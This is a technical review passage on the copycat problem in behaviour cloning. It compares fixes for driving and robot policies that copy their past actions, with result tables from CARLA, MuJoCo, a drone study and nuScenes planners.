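Driving also differs from these tasks in ways that encourage copying. The current camera image shows the traffic light, so a driving policy can often use the past as a substitute for the scene, whereas the memory tasks can't be solved without the past. CARLA's expert is a single program that may brake for hundreds of frames in a row, while many of the robot demonstrations came from people with varied strategies. Many of the driving policies tested for copying were regression policies that predicted only the next action. The regression policies in Torne and colleagues' tests are the closest match. They showed signs of copying, yet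 a longer history raised their success on five of six tasks.

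## Whether the gains carry over to camera images and simulated driving

Several remedies for copying produced large gains on simulated robots when the policy observed joint positions. In a camera image with tens of thousands of pixels, the cue that reveals the past action is much harder to separate from the useful information. Most direct comparisons on images come from three papers: the 2021 paper on keyframe weighting and the 2022 papers on priming (PrimeNet) and residual prediction.

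### Simulated robots seen as images

In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained policies on three MuJoCo tasks from two successive rendered images, each 128 pixels square. For the 2020 adversarial method, they started from the published code, upgraded its image network and retuned its settings. Chuang and colleagues added residual prediction to the comparison a year later. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation across trained policies.

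| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 601 ± 168 | 4 ± 5 | 481 ± 40 |
| History policy | 740 ± 35 | 615 ± 41 | 614 ± 107 |
| Adversary | 735 ± 106 | 270 ± 168 | 534 ± 99 |
| History dropout | 617 ± 111 | 96 ± 40 | 594 ± 61 |
| Keyframe weighting (softmax) | 951 ± 117 | 819 ± 96 | 769 ± 97 |
| Residual prediction (2022) | 894 ± 38 | 914 ± 115 | 800 ± 58 |
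| DAgger, 100 expert labels | 745 ± 157 | 936 ± 86 | 598 ± 26 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert labels | 1034 ± 45 | 822 ± 186 | 699 ± 111 |

The adversary's gains disappeared on images. It had nearly quadrupled the history policy's reward on Hopper when the input was joint positions, but with images it scored about the same as plain cloning on Hopper and less than half as much on HalfCheetah. History dropout averaged a lower reward than plain cloning on all three tasks. Only the drops on HalfCheetah are clearly larger than the spread between runs, so the safest conclusion is that neither method helped.

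Keyframe weighting and residual prediction raised the average reward on every task, by 21% to 49%. The differences between the two methods are within the spread of the results. On Ant and Reacher, which the 2021 paper didn't test from images, residual prediction did slightly better than keyframe weighting (860 against 790 on Ant, and −62 against −71 on Reacher), and both beat plain cloning.

The 2021 results are averages over three trained policies. Chuang and colleagues give the number as five, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2D their averages for the older methods are identical to those from 2021. They probably reused the earlier scores, in which case they never ran the older methods alongside residual prediction on these tasks.

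### Giving and withholding the car's speed

In their 2021 driving test, Wen and colleagues trained three policies per method on the CARLA100 recordings and tested them on the dense-traffic routes of CARLA NoCrash. They ran the comparison twice, once with the car's measured speed as an input and once without.

| Method | Success with speed (%) | Success without speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 |
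| History policy | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| Adversary | 35.7 ± 3.6 | 27.4 ± 4.1 |
| History dropout | 34.0 ± 2.6 | 25.3 ± 5.4 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 |
| DAgger, 120,000 expert labels | 35.2 ± 3.1 | 28.3 ± 3.5 |

Adding past frames lowered the success rate from 42.7% to 33.0% when the policies received the car's speed as an input, but raised it from 9.2% to 25.7% when they didn't. Without speed or past frames, a policy has no information about how fast the car is going. Single-frame policies without the speed input drove at an average of 35 kilometres an hour, more than twice as fast as those with it, and crashed in 85 of 100 episodes.

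Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the information in past frames. Most of the recordings show light traffic, where the main information missing from a single image is the car's own speed. When a policy receives the speed directly, past frames add little useful information but still let it copy its past actions. Without the speed, the policy needs the frames to estimate it, and this benefit outweighs the harm from copying.

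With speed given, keyframe weighting was the best fix for the history policy, but it only matched the single-frame policy. With speed withheld, keyframe weighting reached 36.8%, below the 42.7% of a policy with one image and a speed reading. Real cars measure their own speed, so an engineer in 2021 could have ignored the past frames and done about as well. The larger gain without speed still shows that a policy can learn to extract useful motion from images. A driver needs this ability to judge the speed of other cars, which no instrument in the policy's own car measures directly.

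Some comparisons are more certain than others. With three trained policies per method, the single-frame policy's lead over the history policy with speed is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The gain from keyframe weighting in the same setting is about four times its standard error, and the history policy's lead without speed is about eleven times its standard error.

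DAgger's weak result is surprising, since it could query the expert 120,000 times. When the policy was given the car's speed, DAgger reduced the number of episodes that ran out of time from about 15 in 100 with plain cloning to about 5, but collisions rose from 52 to 60. History dropout had almost the same effect. Both methods therefore seem to have reduced inertia without improving the success rate, because many of the cars that no longer got stuck crashed instead. DAgger may also have had less to add here than in other tests, because the CARLA100 recordings already show the expert recovering from small errors after disturbances to 10% of its actions.

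### The 2022 tests without speed

Both 2022 papers withheld the car's speed from every policy, which makes history necessary and gives a remedy more room to improve the result. Both again trained three policies per method on CARLA100 and tested them in NoCrash's dense traffic. Chuang and colleagues tested residual prediction, while Wen and colleagues tested priming and the simple average of a single-frame policy and a history policy. Neither paper tested the other's method, so the table below combines results from both.

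The last column, calculated from the others, gives timeouts as a share of episodes without a collision, because a car that crashes early cannot time out.

| Method | Successes per 100 | Collisions per 100 | Timeouts per 100 | Timeouts among crash-free episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 ± 3.5 | 11.1 ± 2.9 | 46 |
| History policy | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 ± 7.9 | 36.1 ± 14.5 | 51 |
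| Adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 34.4 ± 8.1 | 35.3 ± 9.6 | 53 |
| History dropout | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 45.3 ± 3.5 | 20.3 ± 5.6 | 36 |
| Average of two policies | 41.7 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 4.0 | 15.0 ± 0.8 | 26 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 33.9 ± 6.6 | 24.8 ± 7.9 | 37 |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 35.0 ± 3.6 | 23.0 ± 7.1 | 35 |
| Priming | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 39.4 ± 5.0 | 12.0 ± 1.9 | 20 |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 5.4 | 23.3 ± 7.6 | 31 |

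Residual prediction and priming both clearly beat the plain history policy. Residual prediction leads priming by 2.7 successes, which is too small a gap to rank them, and in regular traffic priming leads with 81.1 successes to 78.1.

Priming leaves fewer cars stuck, while residual prediction leads to fewer crashes, possibly because priming relies on an action computed from the newest frame alone, which can't show speed, whereas residual prediction has a separate stream for changes over time. The type of failure matters more in choosing between them than the small difference in success.

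Keyframe weighting, averaging and DAgger all reached about 42 successes. Each lead over plain cloning is only about one and a half times its standard error, mostly because the three history policies differed so much. Keyframe weighting has more support from other tests. It gained about 11 points in the 2021 test without speed, and it raised successes from 67.1 to 74.4 in regular traffic in 2022. It also raised successes from 23.7 to 38.7 in a different network, which used the two-stream design of residual prediction but with the full history in both streams.

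Timeouts are an imperfect measure of inertia, since Wen and colleagues attribute them to wrong routes and traffic jams as well as failed starts. The single-frame policy received neither speed nor past frames, yet nearly half of its crash-free episodes ran out of time, so copying can't explain all timeouts. The empty town gives a cleaner measure because no traffic can block the car. There, the history policy timed out in 20.0 of 100 episodes, the adversary in 26.0, keyframe weighting in 9.3 and priming in 8.6.

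### How much the baseline matters

The 2021 and 2022 tests both include the history policy without speed, with the same routes, recordings and number of frames. In 2021 it crashed in 61 of 100 episodes and timed out in about 13. In 2022 it crashed in 30 and timed out in 36. The main problem therefore appears to be collisions in the 2021 test but inertia in the 2022 test.

The teams had made a few changes that look minor. The older policy predicted throttle and brake separately, while the newer one predicted a single number for acceleration. They also raised the learning rate and the batch size. No experiment separates these changes, so the cause of the shift is unknown, but the amount of inertia a remedy can remove depends heavily on how the policy represents its actions and how the team trains it.

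The change of format may also have affected the ranking, because Wen and colleagues report that using a single acceleration value improved every method except the adversary. The adversary was slightly ahead of plain cloning in 2021 and slightly behind it in 2022. It has therefore shown no reliable benefit in driving from images, but the evidence that it does harm is also weak.

### New weather and a new town

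Chuang and colleagues also tested the policies in unfamiliar weather and in a second town. Their published success counts almost certainly contain an error. Each episode ends in success, a collision or a timeout, so the counts of these three outcomes should add up to the number of episodes, which was 50 for the new weather and 100 for the new town. For the history policy in dense traffic, they add up to about 41 and 111.

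All results are for dense traffic. Swapping the new-weather and new-town success counts for the single-frame, history and residual-prediction policies brings their totals to within about one episode of 50 and 100. The other policies' totals are already close. The next table makes this swap and marks the three policies with an asterisk. The timeout counts, which the supplement *Resolving Copycat Problems via Residual Action Prediction* repeats, need no change.

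| Method | New weather: successes of 50 | New weather: timeouts of 50 | New town: successes of 100 | New town: timeouts of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy* | 2.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| History policy* | 15.3 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 52.0 |
| Adversary | 8.7 | 23.0 | 8.3 | 43.3 |
| History dropout | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 34.0 |
| Keyframe weighting | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 38.0 |
| DAgger | 14.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 36.7 |
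| Residual prediction* | 25.7 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 30.7 |

Residual prediction had the most successes in both settings, with or without the correction. The correction matters more for keyframe weighting. As published, keyframe weighting more than doubled the history policy's successes in new weather (13.7 against 6.0) but added almost nothing in the new town (16.3 against 15.3). After the swap, it had a large gain in the new town and almost none in new weather. In regular traffic, keyframe weighting beat plain cloning in both settings, with 34.0 successes against 27.0 in new weather and 33.3 against 26.0 in the new town.

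All the policies drove badly in the new town. In dense traffic, the history policy timed out in about half of its episodes, and even residual prediction failed in four out of five. A policy that relies less on the shortcut can still fail to recognise streets unlike those in its recordings.

Residual prediction without a speed input succeeded in 52% of dense-traffic episodes in the training town and weather, 51% in new weather and 19% in the new town. Codevilla's 2019 policy, which received one image and the measured speed, succeeded in 42%, 47% and 23%. The comparison is rough because the two policies had different training data and settings, but it suggests that the best history method of 2022, without a speed reading, performed only about as well as a single-frame policy that had one.

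### How independent the evidence is

The three papers are not fully independent, because Chuan Wen and Yang Gao co-wrote all of them. But they also co-wrote the 2020 paper on the adversary, so the adversary's poor results on images are unlikely to be due to careless setup by a team unfamiliar with it.

The two 2022 papers also share their baseline results to the last decimal. For example, the history policy's 34.1 successes in both papers come from the same set of three trained policies. If those policies did badly by chance, both priming and residual prediction would look better than they should. This is a real concern because the history policy's results vary widely, with a spread of 7.5 for successes and 14.5 for timeouts.

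The setting was also narrow. The scripted expert acted more regularly than a person would and reacted to things the camera couldn't show. All the driving networks used the 2019 design by Codevilla and colleagues, with a standard ResNet-34 image network. History policies received their past frames as extra colour channels. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods already drove better on CARLA, but say they aimed to isolate the copycat problem. That is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but it doesn't show how much a remedy would improve a stronger driving policy.

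Tests by other groups cover only parts of the comparison. Seo and colleagues reran the adversary and residual prediction only on joint positions, and their own CARLA test used an image network with fixed weights. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) independently reports the underlying problem in a policy that follows the car in front. The system converts its images into top-down maps of features, then aligns the maps from two past frames with the current one. The shifts of irrelevant background features then reveal how the policy's own car has moved. The network learned to rely on this motion and could not drive effectively in closed loop, so the system masks the irrelevant features. This finding supports the diagnosis but doesn't help rank the earlier remedies.

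### Newer CARLA benchmarks

Wen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the standard benchmark might be too easy for policies to benefit from using history, and called for one with more congestion and less predictable traffic. The CARLA Leaderboard and Bench2Drive come closer to this. *Driving on Memory* describes Bench2Drive as 220 test routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario, with training recordings from 12 towns. A planner that receives only the car's own state and past path fails on Bench2Drive. Scores also fell sharply when *Driving on Memory* replaced the current camera images with stored views from earlier drives, so a policy that ignores current traffic is unlikely to do well.

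*CarLLaVA* (2024), a driving model built on a language model, gives some evidence on whether past frames help on the CARLA Leaderboard. The base version received one frame from one camera and most often failed by hitting the car in front. A version given past frames seemed to have fewer of these collisions, but its overall score was no higher. This resembles the NoCrash result with speed as an input, where past frames brought no overall gain. It isn't evidence of copying, because *CarLLaVA* didn't test for it and Leaderboard scores vary widely between repeated submissions of the same model.

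Driving policies have also improved much since 2019. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares policies that output steering and pedal commands directly, as those in the NoCrash tests did. Its own model successfully completes 55.0% of the Bench2Drive routes, while three older models complete between 5.5% and 25.6%. Differences this large between whole systems could easily hide gains like those from the copycat remedies, or make them unnecessary. Finding out would require adding the remedies to a current model.

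Tests of inertia on Bench2Drive need a carefully chosen measure. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's comfort score strongly favours cars that stand still, so a policy with severe inertia could appear to drive smoothly. In the 2026 comparison, the model with 55.0% success scored much lower for comfort than one with 7.3%. *Comfortably Stuck* also found that the default controller often replaces the model's predicted steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. A good turn may therefore come from the controller rather than the policy.

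### Gaze, attention and planted cues

Two 2025 papers test remedies for causal confusion on Bench2Drive. Both train the image network to respond mainly to the parts of the picture that matter, and neither compares its method with keyframe weighting, priming or residual prediction.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they drove in CARLA or played Atari games. They turned each gaze point into a soft spot on a mask and blended in fainter spots from nearby frames. An added training loss then pushes the network's activity to match the mask. The driving data is 71 minutes of human driving on ten tasks, which the team chose because they had high potential for causal confusion. Using a human expert is an advantage over the NoCrash tests, which used a scripted one.

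GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on the familiar routes and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. These figures come from one trained model per method, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

The paper also describes a "confounded" Atari test, in which a marker in the image shows the previous action. GABRIL's average gain over plain cloning was 27.1% in this test, compared with 13.0% on the original screens. The marker still hurt GABRIL's scores, which were lower in 11 of the 15 games than plain cloning's scores without the marker. The paper describes no such marker for driving, so its CARLA result can't show whether gaze protects a policy from copying its past actions.

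*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same driving recordings but needs no eye tracker. A vision-language model lists the objects in a recording and chooses those that matter for the expert's action. The training loss then penalises network activity elsewhere in the image.

Their confounded setting adds a cue to the driving images. A red circle at the top imitates a brake light, and arrows show the steering direction. The arrows' thickness shows how much throttle the car applied in the previous time step. A single frame therefore shows at least part of the past action, much as in the Atari tests. The table gives CARLA driving scores with standard errors, from ten routes with two random seeds each.

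| Images | Familiar routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 ± 3.9 | 30.2 ± 2.8 |
| With action icons | 44.7 ± 3.9 | 26.8 ± 2.8 |

On the original images, the method did much better than plain cloning, which scored 47.8 on familiar routes and 12.2 on new ones. Its lead over the best method that used human gaze was only about two points, less than the standard error. Adding the icons lowered its score on familiar routes by almost 18 points, although it was still the best method tested. The drop suggests that the penalty on activity outside the important objects doesn't completely suppress the icons, even though they are at the edge of the picture.

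Gong and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm whose policy received the last two camera frames. "Confounded" in this experiment means that irrelevant objects lie in the background, so it doesn't test copying from history. With those objects present, the robot lifted a carrot in seven of ten attempts and pulled a pot in six with their method. With plain cloning, it lifted the carrot once and never pulled the pot.

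A mask can cover an icon or a stray object because each has a fixed place in the image, unlike the motion between two camera frames. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the confusion arises over time.

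## Whether the copying stops or moves to another input

A higher success rate doesn't prove that a policy has stopped copying its past actions. Lee added a safety filter to six trained drone policies. The filter slows or diverts the drone near obstacles that its depth camera has seen in the last 15 seconds. It raised every policy's success rate by 30 to 34 percentage points. But it left the trained networks unchanged, and five of the six copied either their last command or their current velocity. To find out whether a remedy has removed the shortcut, researchers need a more direct test of how the policy uses its inputs.

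### Predicting a policy from its own actions

In 2020, Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict each of a policy's actions from the previous nine. On Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert, 0.0011 for the history policy and 0.0023 after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore about doubled the prediction error, but the policy's actions were still much more predictable than the expert's.

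For five of the six tasks, the table gives the prediction error as a percentage of the expert's. The last column gives the share of the reward gap that the adversarial method closed between the history policy and the expert.

| Task | History policy | After adversarial training | Reward gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| Humanoid | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Reacher | 22% | 205% | 19% |
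| Walker2d | 19% | 124% | 38% |
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 55% | 83% |

Both the error and the reward rose on every task, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the method works, but the sizes of the two increases don't match. On Humanoid, the error rose sevenfold while the reward barely rose. On Reacher and Walker2d, the policies' actions became harder to predict than the expert's, yet these policies closed less of the reward gap than those on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

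One reason for the mismatch is that an action can be hard to predict without being a response to the scene. On Hopper, if random noise didn't otherwise change the history policy's behaviour, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 to its actions would make them as hard to predict as the expert's, but the policy would copy as much as before. The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because the actions of a car waiting in a traffic jam are perfectly predictable even when the car is responding correctly to the traffic.

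Keyframe weighting gave similar results in 2021. In CARLA, the error was 0.0160 for the expert, 0.0097 for the history policy without weighting and 0.0119 with it. Withholding the car's speed lowered the history policy's error to 0.0074, and weighting raised it to 0.0131. On Walker2D from images, weighting closed 6% of the gap in predictability but raised the reward by a quarter. Wen and colleagues call the measure "not a direct metric" and conclude that there may be room for improvement.

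### Recovering the previous action from the network

A *probe* is a small network trained to recover a given quantity from another network's internal features. In 2020, Wen and colleagues used one on Hopper to predict the previous action from a policy's embedding and the correct current action. The probe's error was 0.0004 for the history policy and 0.0060 for a policy trained with the adversary. Predicting from the current action alone gave an error of 0.0050, so the embedding of the policy trained with the adversary did not improve the prediction.

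This is good evidence that the adversary worked as intended, but it applies to the version without the information bottleneck, which earned only 38% of the expert's reward on Hopper. Removing nearly all the excess information about the previous action was therefore not enough to make the policy perform well. A probe also cannot prove that information is absent, because a different network might still recover it.

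Chuang and colleagues used a probe to predict the previous action from the features of driving policies in CARLA. They didn't give the probe the correct current action, so even features that merely determine the right action would reveal much of the previous one. The probe's error was 0.050 with keyframe weighting, 0.048 for the history policy, and 0.075 for the memory summary used in residual prediction. The higher error for residual prediction is hard to interpret, because the history policy's features have to contain nearly everything it needs to choose an action, whereas residual prediction also gets information from a separate network that processes the current frame. Its summary could therefore contain less about the previous action simply because it needs to contain less information overall.

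Keyframe weighting left the previous action almost as easy to recover from the network as before, although the policy drove better. This is expected, because weighting changes how heavily training penalizes copying but doesn't remove any information. A probe measures what information is available in a network, so testing whether the policy uses that information requires changing the input.

### Replacing the past with the current frame

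Chuang and colleagues did this on held-out recordings of a moving car. They chose frames in which the policy would normally keep driving, then replaced its six past frames with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to be standing still, although the current frame was unchanged. A policy that continues its apparent past motion should therefore stop.

| Policy | Decisions that changed to a stop (%) |
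|---|---|
| History policy | 40.9 |
| Keyframe weighting | 23.0 |
| Residual prediction | 16.2 |

The test gives more direct evidence of copying than a probe does, and it suggests that both remedies reduce the policy's dependence on apparent past motion without eliminating it. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the history policy ignores the current scene and repeats its previous action in nearly half of the cases. The test doesn't establish this, because some of the stops could be reactions to an unfamiliar history. Seven identical frames are an unusual input, since pedestrians and other vehicles often move even when a recorded car is stationary.

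Some dependence on history is legitimate, because these policies had no speed reading and could judge the car's speed only from past frames. A single-frame policy would score a perfect zero on this test, yet it completed only 13 of 100 dense-traffic episodes. The percentages also come from somewhat different sets of frames, because each policy's set includes only frames in which that policy would have kept driving.

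The reverse test would be closer to the failure at the traffic light. It would give a stopped policy a history of movement and measure how often it pulled away when the road was clear. Chuang and colleagues don't report this test.

Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial histories by keeping the recorded past and changing only the car's destination. Each new goal is as far from the starting point as the original one, so a planner that just maintains its speed will still travel about the right distance. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting a planner that copies its past direction than one that copies its speed.

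### A drone that followed its last command

Lee's November 2026 study of the drone controller Aero-VPA combines input tests with flights. The simulated drone has a colour and depth camera with a 73-degree field of view and must visit three to six waypoints, 10 to 40 metres apart, in a forest of fixed tree trunks. The policy receives the camera image, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, and measurements of the drone's own state, including its velocity and the last velocity command the controller sent. Lee included this command so that another part of the system could predict the effect of each action.

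Three cloned policies failed all 60 of their missions. The main one crashed on 52% of them and ran out of time on the rest, despite its tiny error on expert recordings. To find out which inputs this policy relied on, Lee took 5,000 held-out expert frames and replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame.

Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the image or the waypoint changed it by only 0.01. After a command swap, the output was close to the expert's action in the frame that supplied the command. The median difference was 0.31, compared with a typical difference of 1.13 between the expert's actions in two such frames. The policy's output therefore depended mainly on the last command and hardly at all on the image or the waypoint.

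Lee then withheld the command and trained a new policy by cloning. Its error on recordings was still only 0.04 metres per second, but swapping the measured velocity now changed its output by 1.17. The shortcut had moved to the measured velocity, which contained nearly the same information as the command. This policy also failed every mission, hitting the ground in 48% of them.

### What DAgger and the remedies changed

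Lee next used DAgger, with an expert program that had a complete map of the trees and took over when the drone was in danger or off course. Each round consisted of 201 training missions. After one round, the policy completed 38 of 180 test missions (21.1%) on its own. After a second round, it completed 12.8%.

For the third round, Lee trained four policies on the same flights, each with a different remedy:

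- withholding the last command;
- withholding both the command and the velocity;
- state dropout, which replaced both values with their averages in half of the training frames;
- keyframe weighting, which sampled a frame up to ten times as often if repeating the last command would have given a large error.

The table gives the median change in output, in metres per second, when Lee swapped each input on expert frames. A dash marks an input that the policy didn't receive.

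| Policy | Command swapped | Velocity swapped | Image swapped | Missions completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cloning, no command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0 |
| DAgger, one round | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 21.1 |
| DAgger, two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 12.8 |
| Three rounds, no command | – | 1.10 | not reported | 11.1 |
| Three rounds, no command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 13.3 |
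| Three rounds, state dropout | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 15.6 |
| Three rounds, keyframe weighting | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 15.6 |

State dropout and keyframe weighting hardly reduced the dependence on the last command. The dropout result fits the argument that a policy can learn to use the scene when an input is missing and still copy that input when it is present, as it always is in flight.

Withholding both values stopped the copying, and the policy began to respond to the image and the waypoint. But its median error on expert recordings rose to 0.31 metres per second, and it completed only 13.3% of missions. Lee describes this policy as underfitted. Part of the difficulty may be that one image can't show how fast the drone is moving, and the drone takes a noticeable fraction of a second to respond to a command. The policy still received some information about the last command through the system's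 prediction of what would happen next. Swapping the command there changed the output by 0.33, although the policy no longer followed the command closely.

These results don't show that the remedies lowered success from 21.1%. All four policies had two more rounds of DAgger data than the one that reached that figure, and success had already fallen to 12.8% after the second round. None of the four differs significantly from the two-round policy. The study has no third-round policy trained without a remedy, so we can't separate the effect of the remedies from that of the additional data. Lee also trained each version only once and ran all the tests in static simulated forests.

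Copying may not have been the main obstacle after DAgger. In 34% of the frames from the second round, the expert's chosen direction lay outside the camera's view or had an invalid depth reading, compared with 3.7% on the expert's own flights. The expert program knew where every tree was, but even a policy that responds perfectly to its camera can't see trees outside the frame.

The result of the swap test also depends on which states it uses. On expert frames, swapping the image changed the one-round DAgger policy's output by only 0.02 metres per second. On states that the policy had reached itself, the median change was 0.17, and in a tenth of cases it was at least 1.41. The policy had therefore learned to use the image in some of the situations where the expert's recordings gave no guidance, which a test on those recordings alone would have missed. It still depended heavily on its last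 command, since swapping that command changed the output by 1.38 on states from the following round.

When the safety filter turns the drone away from a tree, it records the new direction as the last command, so a copying policy will continue that way. Lee suspected that this explained some of the filter's benefit. But the policy that received neither command nor velocity gained 31.7 points, about as much as the others, so copying doesn't seem to have been necessary for the gain. Lee hasn't yet tested the filter with a simple controller that flies straight towards each waypoint, which would show how much the learned policies contribute.

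### When copying is an exact solution

More varied data might eventually teach some policies not to copy, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) argues that no amount of data would remove the shortcut for one kind of robot policy. In such a policy, a large base policy proposes an action b, and a small network adds a correction Δ. When the robot goes wrong, an operator takes over and performs the action h. The training label for the correction is h − b.

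Suppose the small network receives the proposed action b as well as the images and the robot's state, written together as x. Its error is then

Δ(x, b) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(x, b)] − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that predicts the operator's whole action. Every correction network therefore has a matching policy with the same error, so training the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

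Suppose the operator would move a joint to 5 degrees. If the base policy proposes 3, the correction should be 2, and if it proposes 7, the correction should be −2. The network can fit both labels by learning that the answer is 5 and subtracting the base policy's proposal. The proposal then cancels out when the correction is added to it, so the small network has to learn to predict the full action from only a few operator examples.

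Subtracting the proposed action is always correct here, because that action is part of the label. But the theorem doesn't show that the robot must fail. With enough examples and a large enough network, cloning the operator could work very well, even though the equivalence would remain.

The evidence comes from a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. Coverage measures how much the pad, in its final position, overlaps the target area.

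| Policy | Success (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5 | 39.3 |
| Correction without the proposed action | 95.0 | 80.4 |
| Correction with the proposed action | 40.0 | 50.9 |

Giving the network the proposed action clearly made the correction much worse. In many failures, the gripper hovered above the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out. It's less certain that this version was worse than no correction. Judging by the percentages, each version probably had about 40 trials, so the drop from 57.5% to 40.0% could be due to chance. This version also had higher coverage than the base policy. The paper also reports a gain from 10.0% to 53.3% on a real plug-insertion task, but the real robot never ran the version that received the proposed action.

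Withholding an input worked much better here than it did for the drone, probably because the robot didn't lose the information. The base policy's proposal still goes into the final action. Only the correction network lacks the full proposal, since it receives the size of the proposed movement but not its direction.

Even so, the shortcut could return through another input. The base policy computes its proposal largely from the same images and robot state that the correction network receives. A capable enough correction network could therefore compute the proposal itself and cancel it, which would make the method equivalent to cloning again. The method seems to work only if the correction network is much less capable than the base policy. The paper doesn't test larger correction networks, or use swaps or probes to check what the small one has learned.

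## What recorded driving and current driving models show

Most tests of remedies for the copycat problem used small networks in simulators, and the expert they imitated was often a program. Recordings of people driving real cars, and the much larger models now trained on them, show whether the shortcut of copying past actions also appears outside those tests.

### A planner without cameras

nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Planners tested on it usually predict the car's path for the next three seconds. The two standard open-loop scores are the average distance from the human driver's path and the share of predicted paths that hit another road user.

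*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received no images. Its 21 inputs described the car's last four positions, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD had fewer collisions (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is only two or three of 4,819 samples. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

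In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. They also added a third score, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road. In the table below, UniAD is another camera-based planner, and "own motion" means the car's ego-motion.

| Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge crossed (%) |
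|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Own motion and command, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

Both camera-based planners performed much worse than the planner without cameras until they were also given data on the car's own motion. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to the version of VAD that had this data, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its plans hardly changed. Altering the speed input changed the plans a great deal.

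### Why the score is also at fault

These results suggest that VAD planned mainly from its own motion. They cast at least as much doubt on the benchmark, because a score that a planner can match without camera images doesn't show whether other planners use their cameras well.

Part of the problem is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes samples, where continuing as before is usually correct. The distance score also depends more on an accurate speed than on almost anything else. Misjudging the car's speed by half a metre per second puts the predicted position 1.5 metres off after three seconds, several times the average error of the best planners. A planner with only cameras has to estimate speed from images, so it can score badly even if it interprets the scene correctly.

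Other features of the test also make the planners harder to compare. The command reveals part of the answer, because the benchmark sets it to "left" or "right" when the recorded car goes on to move more than two metres sideways. The grid that Zhai and colleagues used to check for collisions was so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' paths appeared to hit something, a rate far larger than the difference between the planners.

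Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of models. UniAD with cameras alone had almost three times the distance error of the planner without cameras, but it crossed the road edge less often. Giving UniAD and VAD the car's own motion as input also reduced their edge crossings, so the information was useful and not merely a shortcut. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends using open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

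### Designs that limit the car's own motion

In response to these findings, several newer planners change how motion and history enter the network. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* introduced AdaptiveAD, a two-branch planner built on VAD, in November 2025. The first branch plans from a top-down map made without the car's motion, while the second includes that motion.

The paper changed the speed input of trained planners to test how much they depend on it. Each cell below gives VAD's number first, then AdaptiveAD's.

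| Speed given to the planner | nuScenes error (m) | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 / 0.47 | 81.2 / 86.4 | 44.4 / 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 / 2.41 | 78.5 / 84.6 | 41.2 / 45.8 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 3.22 / 2.74 | 67.9 / 76.6 | 22.8 / 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 / 4.08 | 51.5 / 61.4 | 14.6 / 19.9 |

AdaptiveAD scored better than VAD in every row, but it was already better before the speed input was changed. With the speed set to zero, both planners' errors on nuScenes grew about ninefold, and both lost almost 30 points on Bench2Drive. The evidence that AdaptiveAD depends less on speed is therefore weak. It is strongest at an unrealistic input of 100 metres per second, where the nuScenes error reached 14.9 metres for VAD and 5.1 metres for AdaptiveAD.

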